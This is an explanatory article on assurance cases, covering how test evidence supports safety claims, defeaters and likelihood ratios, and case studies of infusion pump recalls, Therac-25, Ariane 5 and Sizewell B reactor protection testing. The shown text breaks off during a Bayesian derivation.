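# Assurance cases: when test evidence justifies a safety or correctness claim

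## How an assurance case turns a test result into support for a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, but the property can also be security, reliability or correctness. The system might be a medical pump, a reactor's shutdown equipment, an airliner's software or an AI model. Much of the evidence consists of test results, but a test result describes only what happened on a few occasions, usually in a laboratory, and the people who depend on the system care about all the others. An assurance case sets out, step by step, the reasons for thinking that the tested occasions are a guide to the others.

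Engineers long managed without such arguments. Investigators studied accidents, authorities turned the lessons into rules, and builders gave assurance by documenting that they had followed the rules. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) considers this effective for such things as building codes, but notes that rules drawn from past accidents do little to prevent new kinds of failure. Modern guidelines focus more on what developers must achieve than on how, yet they can still leave the reasoning unstated. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, argues that compliance with accepted practice works well in a stable field with long experience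 behind it, but less well where the technology changes fast. Britain's Ministry of Defence therefore requires explicit safety arguments in its standards.

In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient at a controlled rate, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case. One reason was that pumps from a broad range of manufacturers had problems with software, reliability, manufacturing and ease of use. Manufacturers had reported the cause of some problems as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of these to design faults that they could have corrected before sale. FDA also expected most new or modified pumps to differ technically from the older pump used as the benchmark for approval, so resemblance to it would not be enough to show whether they were safe.

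### Claims, arguments and evidence

FDA names three elements of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is information that bears on a claim: test data, analysis, established facts or expert opinion. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the reasons for thinking the evidence is sufficient. The case has one broad claim at the top, such as "this pump is adequately safe for use on a hospital ward". This is divided into narrower claims, often one for each hazard, which are divided again until each is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support it directly.

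Two notations for drawing assurance cases are common. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard and builds on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held in the 1950s that formal logic misdescribes how people argue in practice. He distinguished the claim, the facts offered for it, the "warrant" (the general rule that lets someone pass from the facts to the claim), and the "backing" (the reasons for trusting that rule). Bishop and colleagues explain that in CAE the facts became the evidence, and the warrant and backing together became the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a "strategy" describes how the goal is divided, and a "solution" points to evidence. Context and assumptions have their own symbols.

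Either notation yields a tree-like diagram with the top claim at one end and the evidence at the other. Rushby finds that the two differ mainly in emphasis, since CAE authors write longer justifications for single steps and GSN authors convey more through the structure. Rushby also complains that some symbols in both notations lack exact definitions, so two readers can interpret the same assumption differently.

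Each step in the tree is either deductive or inductive. In a deductive step, the upper claim must be true if the lower claims are. In an inductive step, the lower claims make the upper one likely, but it could still be false. Suppose a pump can run only on mains power or battery. The claim "it detects air on every power source" follows deductively from "it detects air on mains" and "it detects air on battery". The claim "it will detect air next time" follows only inductively from "it detected air in 300 trials". Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues note in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that inductive steps typically dominate in safety cases.

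In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter kind of case that uses as few non-deductive steps as possible, because they argue that gaps in the reasoning can conceal flaws. They add a side-claim, which states what must hold for the step to be deductive. In the power example, the side-claim is that mains and battery are the only sources. A reviewer can challenge that claim directly, and the case's author must then produce evidence for it or admit that there is none.

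### From a test report to a pump on the ward

An infusion pump must stop when air enters the line, because a bubble that reaches a blood vessel can cause an embolism. Healio (2024) lists stroke, heart attack and death among the possible results. According to FDA guidance, air can enter when staff do not fill the line completely before use, when a connection is loose or broken, or when the tubing set does not suit the pump. Suppose a manufacturer's engineer injects air into a pump's line 300 times and reports that the pump stopped every time. Three claims, each stronger than the one before, connect this report to the pump's use on a hospital ward.

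*The tests ran and the pump passed.* Even this modest claim adds an assumption to the report, namely that the record is accurate and that "passed" was the right verdict. Something had to decide, on each trial, whether the pump's response was correct. That something is the test oracle: a specification, a second program, a person or a model. Here it might be a short script that watches the motor signal and checks that it drops within the permitted time. Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which software testing can fail to support the claim it is meant for:

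- test cases that do not capture the safety requirement
- imperfect coverage
- a faulty oracle
- testers who depart from the procedure
- testers who test the wrong version by accident
- results that become corrupted between collection and analysis

Only the first two concern the choice of tests. The other four would remain however many tests were run, which is a reason to doubt the common reaction to a failure that "they didn't test it enough".

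The claim *the pump stops on the tested inputs* extends beyond the laboratory test to the product itself. It adds the assumption that the pumps in hospitals match the tested pump in every respect that matters, and that they would respond to the same bubble in the same way when nobody is testing them. A recall of Zyno Medical's Z-800 pumps shows how the match can fail. According to an FDA *Infusion Pump Recall* bulletin, the company released some of the pumps with incorrect software versions that had not gone through the required verification and validation testing. This put several functions at risk, including detection of air in the line. Even careful tests of the correct version would have been evidence about different software. MedTech Dive reported no serious injuries, and noted that the recall began eight months after an earlier one of the same pumps. FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* bulletin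 on the earlier recall described a defect in the detection algorithm that could let a 1.0 mL bubble through to the patient. FDA recorded the cause as "process change control", which suggests a mishandled change more than a bad original design.

Most of the uncertainty enters with the claim that *the pump stops in use*, because the engineer now generalises from 300 bubbles to every bubble on every ward. This assumes that the trials represent real use, and engineers describe how well they do so with two measures. The operational profile is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use, including different bubble sizes, flow rates, fluids, tubing and power sources. Coverage is the share of code, requirements or situations that a set of tests exercises. A test suite can have high coverage but match the operational profile poorly. For example, one large bubble might exercise every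 line of the alarm code, while most bubbles on wards are small.

Leaving a single operating condition out of testing can be enough to miss a fault. Whooley (2023), in *Eitan Medical's Sapphire infusion pump recall is Class I*, reported on 1,383 pumps in the United States whose software could fail to detect air when they ran on battery power. Air-detection tests done only with the pump plugged in could have missed this fault, however often they were repeated. FDA asks manufacturers to test the complete system, including tubing and accessories, in each available configuration, or explain why results from a few configurations hold for the others.

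Each of these assumptions can be false. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. A passed test supports a claim about use only if seven conditions hold.

| Condition | A defeater in the case of the pump |
|---|---|
| A correct oracle | The script accepts a stop that comes too late |
| Realistic inputs | The engineer injects only large bubbles |
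| Enough tests | A pump that misses one bubble in 1,000 would probably pass all 300 trials |
| The same system tested as fielded | The factory installs a different software version |
| Independence of test from product | One engineer misreads the requirement, then writes both the detection code and the script |
| A system that does not behave differently under test | The bench setup switches on a service mode with a more sensitive air sensor |
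| Trustworthy test artefacts | A logging fault deletes the failed trials |

Two sources of evidence are independent when they share no cause that would make both wrong together. The engineer in the table mistakenly believes that a 1.0 mL bubble is harmless, so the code lets it through and the script marks the trial as a pass. The code and script agree because both reflect that mistake. Hawkins and colleagues want authors to look for the same problem on a larger scale by asking whether separate lines of argument in a case share an underlying weakness.

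Test artefacts are whatever a test produces or relies on: inputs, expected results, simulators, logs, verdicts and reports. Whoever writes an assurance case must decide how far to check these artefacts and the tools used to make them. In an example about an imaginary insulin pump, Hawkins and colleagues raise the possibility that a commercial word processor corrupted the design document. They answer that there are no field reports of such faults, and that testing and analysis of the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway, so they do not propose to verify the word processor.

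Their list of six failures does not include a system that behaves differently under test. The omission is reasonable for an ordinary pump, which cannot recognise a test and would behave differently only because of an accident of the setup, such as the service mode.

### How much a passed test is worth

Evidence can be accurate and relevant and still count for little. The usual way to express this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a test result is if the claim is true than if it is false:

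likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The statistician I. J. Good defined the "weight of evidence" as the logarithm of the ratio, so a result that doesn't change the odds has weight zero.

We can use the 300 clean trials to compare a good pump that never misses a bubble with three different bad ones. We assume that the trials are independent and that the evaluator starts undecided, at 50%.

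| The bad pump | Chance that it passes all 300 trials | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the pump is good, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses 1 bubble in 100 | 5% | about 20 | 95% |
| misses 1 bubble in 1,000 | 74% | about 1.35 | 57% |
| misses air only on battery, with all trials on mains | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The test report is the same in every row, but it is strong evidence against a frequent fault and only weak evidence against a rare one. It is no evidence against the battery fault, because a pump with that fault passes the test exactly as often as a good pump.

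More trials on mains power would help detect the rare fault but not the battery fault. In practice the evaluator does not know which fault to fear, which limits how much repeating the test can help. Suppose the evaluator thinks a bad pump has a 30% chance of having a fault that shows only on battery. A bad pump then passes at least 30% of the time, however many trials the engineer runs on mains. A good pump is therefore at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely to pass as a bad one, and an evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the pump is good can never become more than 77% confident from these trials. A handful of trials on battery power would raise that limit, provided the fault shows readily there.

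Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, derive the general rule. Let C be the claim, E₁ the evidence already in hand and E₂ a further piece. Then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is how much E₂ increases support for the claim. It is largest when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. After 300 passes, a 301st is already expected, so it adds little. A clean result from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, is harder to predict from those passes and so adds more.

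However, adding a different kind of evidence may not increase confidence. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright on cases with two "legs", such as a proof and a set of tests. Such a case may justify no more confidence than one leg alone, and in theory it can justify less, because the second leg may cast doubt on something in the first.

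The ratio is useful even without numbers. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against numerical values and recommend judging it informally. In their example, developers offer evidence that an oracle is sound: they validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. Without further information about the requirements or the oracle, Bloomfield and Rushby value this evidence at zero, although it seems fairly strong at first. If the requirements have changed even a little, the old record doesn't show how the oracle judges the changed ones, so an oracle that is unsound for the new version could have the same record.

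### What was measured and what is useful

Assurance 2.0 builds this caution into the structure of the case by requiring two claims where authors often write one, a lower claim about something measured and an upper claim about something useful. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the measured claim as what the evidence is and the useful claim as what it means. For the pump, the measured claim might be that 300 injections of at least 1.0 mL of air, on mains power, were each followed by a stop within two seconds. The useful claim is that the pump stops when air enters the line on a ward. To connect them, the author has to cite a theory, here the statistical theory of random testing, and show that its conditions hold. One condition is that the tests follow the operational profile. Comparing the two claims reveals a possible problem with that condition, because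 the tests were all run on mains power and a pump on a ward may also run on battery.

The measured claim must be precise. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of "passed N tests", which could also be true of an unreliable system, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim has to be that the system met N demands in succession without failure, and that the testers observed no other failures.

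They also retell a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, and had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot, the fuel system 1.55 and the engines 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But every plane in the sample had survived, so the figures measured how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes. The counts were correct, and the error lay in the step from the measured claim, about damage, to the useful one, about survival. A pump maker that estimates how often its pumps miss air by counting the alarms they log would be making the same mistake, since a missed bubble triggers no alarm.

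### Looking for defeaters

People who write assurance cases usually want the system to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as "building a case to support the system", which exposes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to review the case only periodically and late. Assurance 2.0 addresses this bias by making the search for defeaters part of writing the case.

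Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a nurse finds a pump still running with air in its line. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the test log came from another software version. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, for example by showing that every trial took place on mains power. The pump may still work on battery, but the 300 passes are no longer a reason to think it does.

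From this they build a theory of confidence, which they call eliminative induction and trace to Francis Bacon. Confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so gross that running the block once would expose it. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which removes three of the four reasons for doubt, and they write the result as 3/4. They insist that this fraction is a count of doubts removed, not a 75% probability that the claim is true. A test that removes no doubt therefore adds no confidence, however well it goes. For the pump, testing a 301st large bubble on mains power adds no confidence if the only remaining doubts concern small bubbles and batteries.

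The method's weakness is that its score depends on which doubts the team lists. A team that thinks of few doubts can remove them all and report a perfect score. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody can complete the list, and compare it to a hazard analysis, which is likewise open to additions. The score also treats a trivial doubt the same as a fatal one. There is still disagreement about whether this or any other method can put a sound number on confidence in a whole case.

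Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, use defeaters without the score. In their software tool, anyone who works on a case or reviews it can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The tool then treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Someone must then investigate. If the doubt is justified, the team must change the argument, and perhaps the pump, or explain why the remaining risk is small enough to accept. If the doubt is mistaken, they can keep the refutation on file for later reviewers who raise it again. The work is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

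Some practitioners go further and reverse the whole case. In eliminative argumentation, they start from "the pump does not stop when air enters the line" and try to refute every reason why that might be so. Bloomfield and colleagues can represent such an argument in their tool, but they prefer a positive case with defeaters set against it. The 2020 paper describes a related idea, the countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier task because one strong defeater is enough, whereas the team making the main case has to answer them all.

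All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the doubt. The claim "we have considered every way in which the tests could mislead us" is a side-claim too, and usually an inductive one. Bloomfield and Rushby add an explicit entry for "other doubts" when they cannot defend that claim, and leave the entry open. FDA reviewers also check the arguments in a pump's safety case against data from pumps already on the market, where a fault that no author imagined may already have occurred.

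## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: evidence carried over from an earlier product

Data from products already on the market can expose a fault in a new one, but manufacturers also use such data as evidence that the new one is sound. For example, they may count software's years of harmless use in an earlier machine as evidence that it is safe in the new one. This reasoning can fail, as it did with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in the 1980s and the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In both cases, the earlier product contained the same software fault but the fault had done no harm there.

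### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

AECL and a French partner made the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older designs for convenience. Both machines could work without the computer, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which physically prevent treatment when the machine is in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on the computer for safety and left out some of the interlocks. One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. The software also contained routines from the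 Therac-20, which AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know.

In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the events that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" (radiotherapy machines), had reduced programming errors, and on that basis they left any remaining software errors out of the analysis. They also assumed that computer errors came only from faulty hardware and from random disturbances such as alpha particles. The tree did include computer errors, with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. AECL justified neither number in its report, and both apparently covered hardware faults only.

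That record provided little evidence. The quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but under questioning explained that this meant "2,700 hours of use". Use is weaker evidence than testing, because in a test somebody compares what the machine did with what it should have done. AECL later told the FDA that it had no single test plan for the software, because it had exercised hardware and software "separately and together over many years".

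A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected the entry and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. It often stopped for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service, and on 11 April the same sequence of keys gave another patient a fatal overdose.

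The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. They found that it depended on how fast she edited the entry. Once an operator had entered a mode and energy, one part of the program looked up the beam settings and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. During this time it called a delay routine several times. The routine checked for edits only while a flag was on, but it switched that flag off after its first run, so the program missed any later edit. Meanwhile, another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the equipment for electron treatment into place. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, which need about 100 times the current because a filter in the X-ray equipment absorbs much of the beam. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch.

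An operator who took longer than eight seconds would not have triggered the fault. The Tyler operator had become faster with practice, so the operational profile at that one hospital had changed in a way that made the fault more likely, even though the machine was the same.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, found the same bug in the centre's Therac-20. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students arrived, and then not for months. Students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses. Protective circuits independent of the computer stopped the beam from turning on in these cases, so nobody was hurt and the Therac-20's injury record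 showed no sign of the fault.

The Therac-25's own record was also misleading. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, points out that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. In February 1986, when a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it, partly because there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". But there had been two earlier overdoses, and AECL knew of at least one.

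### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board's report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one backup.

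Part of this software aligned the system before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let a countdown halted in its last seconds restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

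The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On flight 501 the value exceeded that limit, so the conversion failed and the unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart under aerodynamic forces.

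Switching to an identical backup makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the other unit probably still works. It does not help with a design fault, because both units run the same program and so have the same fault.

The developers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Nobody had fully analysed which values horizontal velocity could take after lift-off. The conclusion was still correct for Ariane 4, because the rocket's path in its first 40 seconds kept the value below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

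A ground test would have revealed the problem by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted Ariane 5 trajectory while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test the unit against it.

The project could also have caught the fault in its simulations of complete flights. It originally planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already and partly for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating sufficiently precise test signals. The board accepted the arguments as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the equipment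 for Ariane 5. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Since the fault appeared on a normal flight path, a single run before launch would probably have revealed it.

### What changed between the products

In both projects, engineers inferred that software would work in a new product because it had worked in an earlier one. This inference assumes that nothing important has changed. The assumption failed for Ariane 5 because the inputs changed, and for the Therac-25 because AECL had removed hardware that made the software's errors harmless.

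The two earlier records were uninformative for different reasons. The Therac-20's fault occurred regularly, and anyone who investigated the blown fuses could have found it. On Ariane 4 the fault could not occur, so more successful flights would have revealed nothing about it. Each had a likelihood ratio of 1 for this fault, like the air-detection trials on mains power for a pump that failed only on battery.

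### What a "proven in use" claim requires

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems, sets conditions under which a manufacturer or user can rely on a component's history and call it "proven in use". According to *Prior use*, a page by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, enough verifiable experience from very similar applications removes the need to follow the standard's own techniques for avoiding design faults.

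The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The user must have at least:

- a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- a way to judge from the data whether the device is suitable for the intended use
- evidence that the application is clearly comparable
- a record of the hours the device has been in use
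- evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, which includes control over versions

*Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not…*, a support page from the control-equipment maker Omron, adds that a good history of use cannot replace certain other requirements, such as calculating the rate of dangerous random hardware failures. If the new conditions of use differ in any way from the earlier ones, the claim also needs analysis and testing.

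Ariane 5 would have failed the requirement for a comparable application. The Therac-20 shows a subtler problem with the requirement to separate safe failures from dangerous ones. A careful record would have classified a blown fuse on that machine as a safe failure, but the same software fault was deadly on the Therac-25. Anyone who transfers such a record therefore has to reclassify its failures for the new product.

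For software, a statistical argument from past use needs further conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that many developers want to simply "put in the numbers" from their operating logs, and argue that this generally won't work. The inputs in future use must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the record. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no such episodes. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical to those in the record.

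Somebody must also have detected every failure, including those that another failure masked or that a protective device made harmless, as on the Therac-20. The record must also not depend on an unnoticed feature of the surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

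Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies these conditions to a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. If the conditions held, that would be more than enough to support a failure rate below one in 10 million hours. But an operating system retains information over time, so a single trial has to cover the whole period from start-up to shutdown, and the same long sequence of inputs will almost never occur twice. The client therefore cannot realistically show that future inputs will follow the recorded distribution. Ladkin considers such a claim close to infeasible, although an annex to IEC 61508 recommends the approach particularly for operating systems. The conditions are much easier to meet for some nuclear protection systems, which start from the same state, respond to an event within a short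 time and then reset.

### Adjusting a record to a new profile

The requirement for an identical distribution is hard to meet even for a protection system, since nobody knows exactly how often each kind of emergency will occur. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to reuse a test record when the mix of demands changes. They divide the demands on a system into classes, such as different kinds of plant incident. The system has passed nᵢ tests from class *i*, which will make up a share pᵢ of the demands in the new use. The probability that the system fails on a demand from that class, qᵢ, is unknown.

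The system's overall probability of failure on demand is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all the classes. The chance that it passes every test is the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. Bishop and Povyakalo consider every combination of qᵢ values that would give the system at least a chance α of passing all the tests, and look for the combination with the worst overall failure probability. With a slightly cautious approximation, the condition becomes

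n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α)

In the worst case, all the unreliability is in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of real use. This gives a bound that holds with confidence 1 − α:

probability of failure on demand ≤ (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. If the tests match real use, the bound is 3 divided by the total number of tests. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 passed tests, in which class 3 is far more common than expected and class 5 correspondingly less common.

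| Class | Tests passed | Share of tests | Share of new use | pᵢ/nᵢ × ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.0008 |

The bound is the largest value in the last column, so it rises from about 0.001 to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, which is 40 times the original figure. In effect, only about 59 of the 3,000 tests count, because six tests of class 3 cannot support a larger number. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger would give about 0.002, which is far too optimistic.

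If the engineers anticipate this shift, they need only 300 extra tests of class 3 to bring the bound back to about 0.001. The worst shift of the same size would then be towards class 1, and would raise the bound by a factor of only 2.3. Running 300 extra tests of every class would increase the original total by half, and the original bound would then hold for any class whose share grows by up to ten percentage points.

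The method still assumes that only one kind of demand can occur at a time, the tests are independent, the oracle catches every failure, and the system has passed every test. It also assumes that the system is as likely to fail on each kind of demand in the new use as it was under test. The method therefore covers a change in the mix of demands but not a change in the system, such as the removal of an interlock.

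The formula gives no useful bound for a class with no tests. If we treat each flight as a demand and put flights that exceed the velocity limit in a separate class, every normal Ariane 5 flight belongs to that class but no Ariane 4 flight does. The Ariane 4 record then can't rule out a failure probability of 100%. But an engineer who treated all rocket launches as one class would get a reassuring number from the same record. The formula helps only if someone first realises that the distinction matters. Two of the board's recommendations would help with this: developers should identify the assumptions their code makes about its inputs, and should include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

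### When reuse is safer than new code

The argument for reusing code is that new code brings new faults, while years of use have exposed many faults in old code and let developers fix them. Even a small change can undo some of that benefit. When AECL planned to correct the Therac-25's software, the FDA objected that the company did not intend to apply its test protocol to later modifications, and insisted on rigorous testing after every change.

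Leveson and Turner call it a "naive assumption" that reusing software makes it safer because people have already used it extensively. They argue that safety is a property of the system in which the software runs, not of the software itself, and that in many cases a complete rewrite with a clean, simple design may be safer. Their evidence is the history of the Therac machines, not a comparison of failure rates. The argument for reuse is strong when the new product runs the same version for the same task, with similar inputs and the same safeguards around it, and when people would have noticed earlier failures. Without these conditions, the old code may still contain fewer faults than a rewrite would, but its record is not enough to show that the new product is safe.

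Developers can also keep old code without relying on its record alone. The Ariane 5 team could have tested the reused software on the new trajectory, or switched off the alignment function at lift-off, as the board later recommended. AECL eventually did something similar. Its later safety analysis, as Leveson and Turner describe it, assigned software events a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and justified the figure by the software's past performance. They object that one figure cannot suit every type of software error. But AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, who found no faulty path in the functions that controlled electron scanning and energy selection. The code was still too complex to give much confidence in those functions. AECL decided against rewriting the whole program and added interlocks for both functions that worked independently of the computer. The Therac-20 had always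 had independent circuits to monitor its scanning.

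## Sizewell B: how many passed tests support a failure probability

Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on the coast of eastern England, also combines software with a safeguard that needs no computer. Its computer-based primary protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when they leave the safe range. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* shows four parallel channels, called guardlines, with a vote between them. The safeguard is a simpler secondary system that can also trip the reactor. For plant faults that both systems cover, automatic protection is lost only if both fail together.

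A protection system rarely has to act, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act correctly when conditions in the plant require it to. Because its task is short and well defined, protection software is one of the few kinds of software for which passed tests can directly support a useful estimate of failure probability.

### Why good development practice was not enough

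The nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, according to a written parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The original requirement was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 per demand. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the industry's experts considered the development process, the tests and the static analysis, but could not agree that this evidence supported the figure with enough confidence.

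Good development practice makes faults less likely, but it does not give a failure probability. Bishop and colleagues argue that experts often underestimate how uncertain the link is between the quality of a process and the dependability of its product. The standard IEC 61508 requires more evidence for higher levels of reliability, but gives no guidance on how confident anyone can be that a system with that evidence is that reliable.

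The experts then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the primary system, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary one. The regulator accepted this figure on qualitative evidence, including an extensive static analysis, which *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes. Engineers ran statistical tests to measure the software's reliability directly only after the plant was licensed, and the results confirmed the regulator's decision.

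*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the campaign ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the system. In a simulated demand, a test rig feeds the system the changing sensor readings that a particular plant fault would produce, and the system should respond with a trip. Nuclear Electric already had experience with such rigs. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme, planned for the second half of 1992, that would test a representative set of the equipment with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

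### From passed tests to a failure probability

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand. It then passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that p is no worse than some target q, the testers need a run of passes so long that a system with p = q would be unlikely to achieve it. If they accept a probability α of being misled in this way, they need

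(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ α, or approximately n ≥ ln(1/α) / q

As before, ln(1/α) is about 3.0 at 95% confidence. At 99% it is about 4.6. The exact numbers of failure-free demands are as follows.

| Target failure probability | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 5,000 demands at Sizewell B were therefore slightly more than the minimum needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the level the regulator recommends. They would have given only 39% confidence in the original target of 1 in 10,000, because a system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 61% chance of passing 5,000. Each tenfold improvement in the target needs ten times as many tests, so demonstrating the rate of one failure in a billion hours expected of some airliner software would take far more testing than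 is practical.

"99% confidence" here describes the procedure: a system worse than the target would pass at most 1% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the target. To get that probability, an assessor has to start from a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p seemed before the tests. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, Bayes' rule gives

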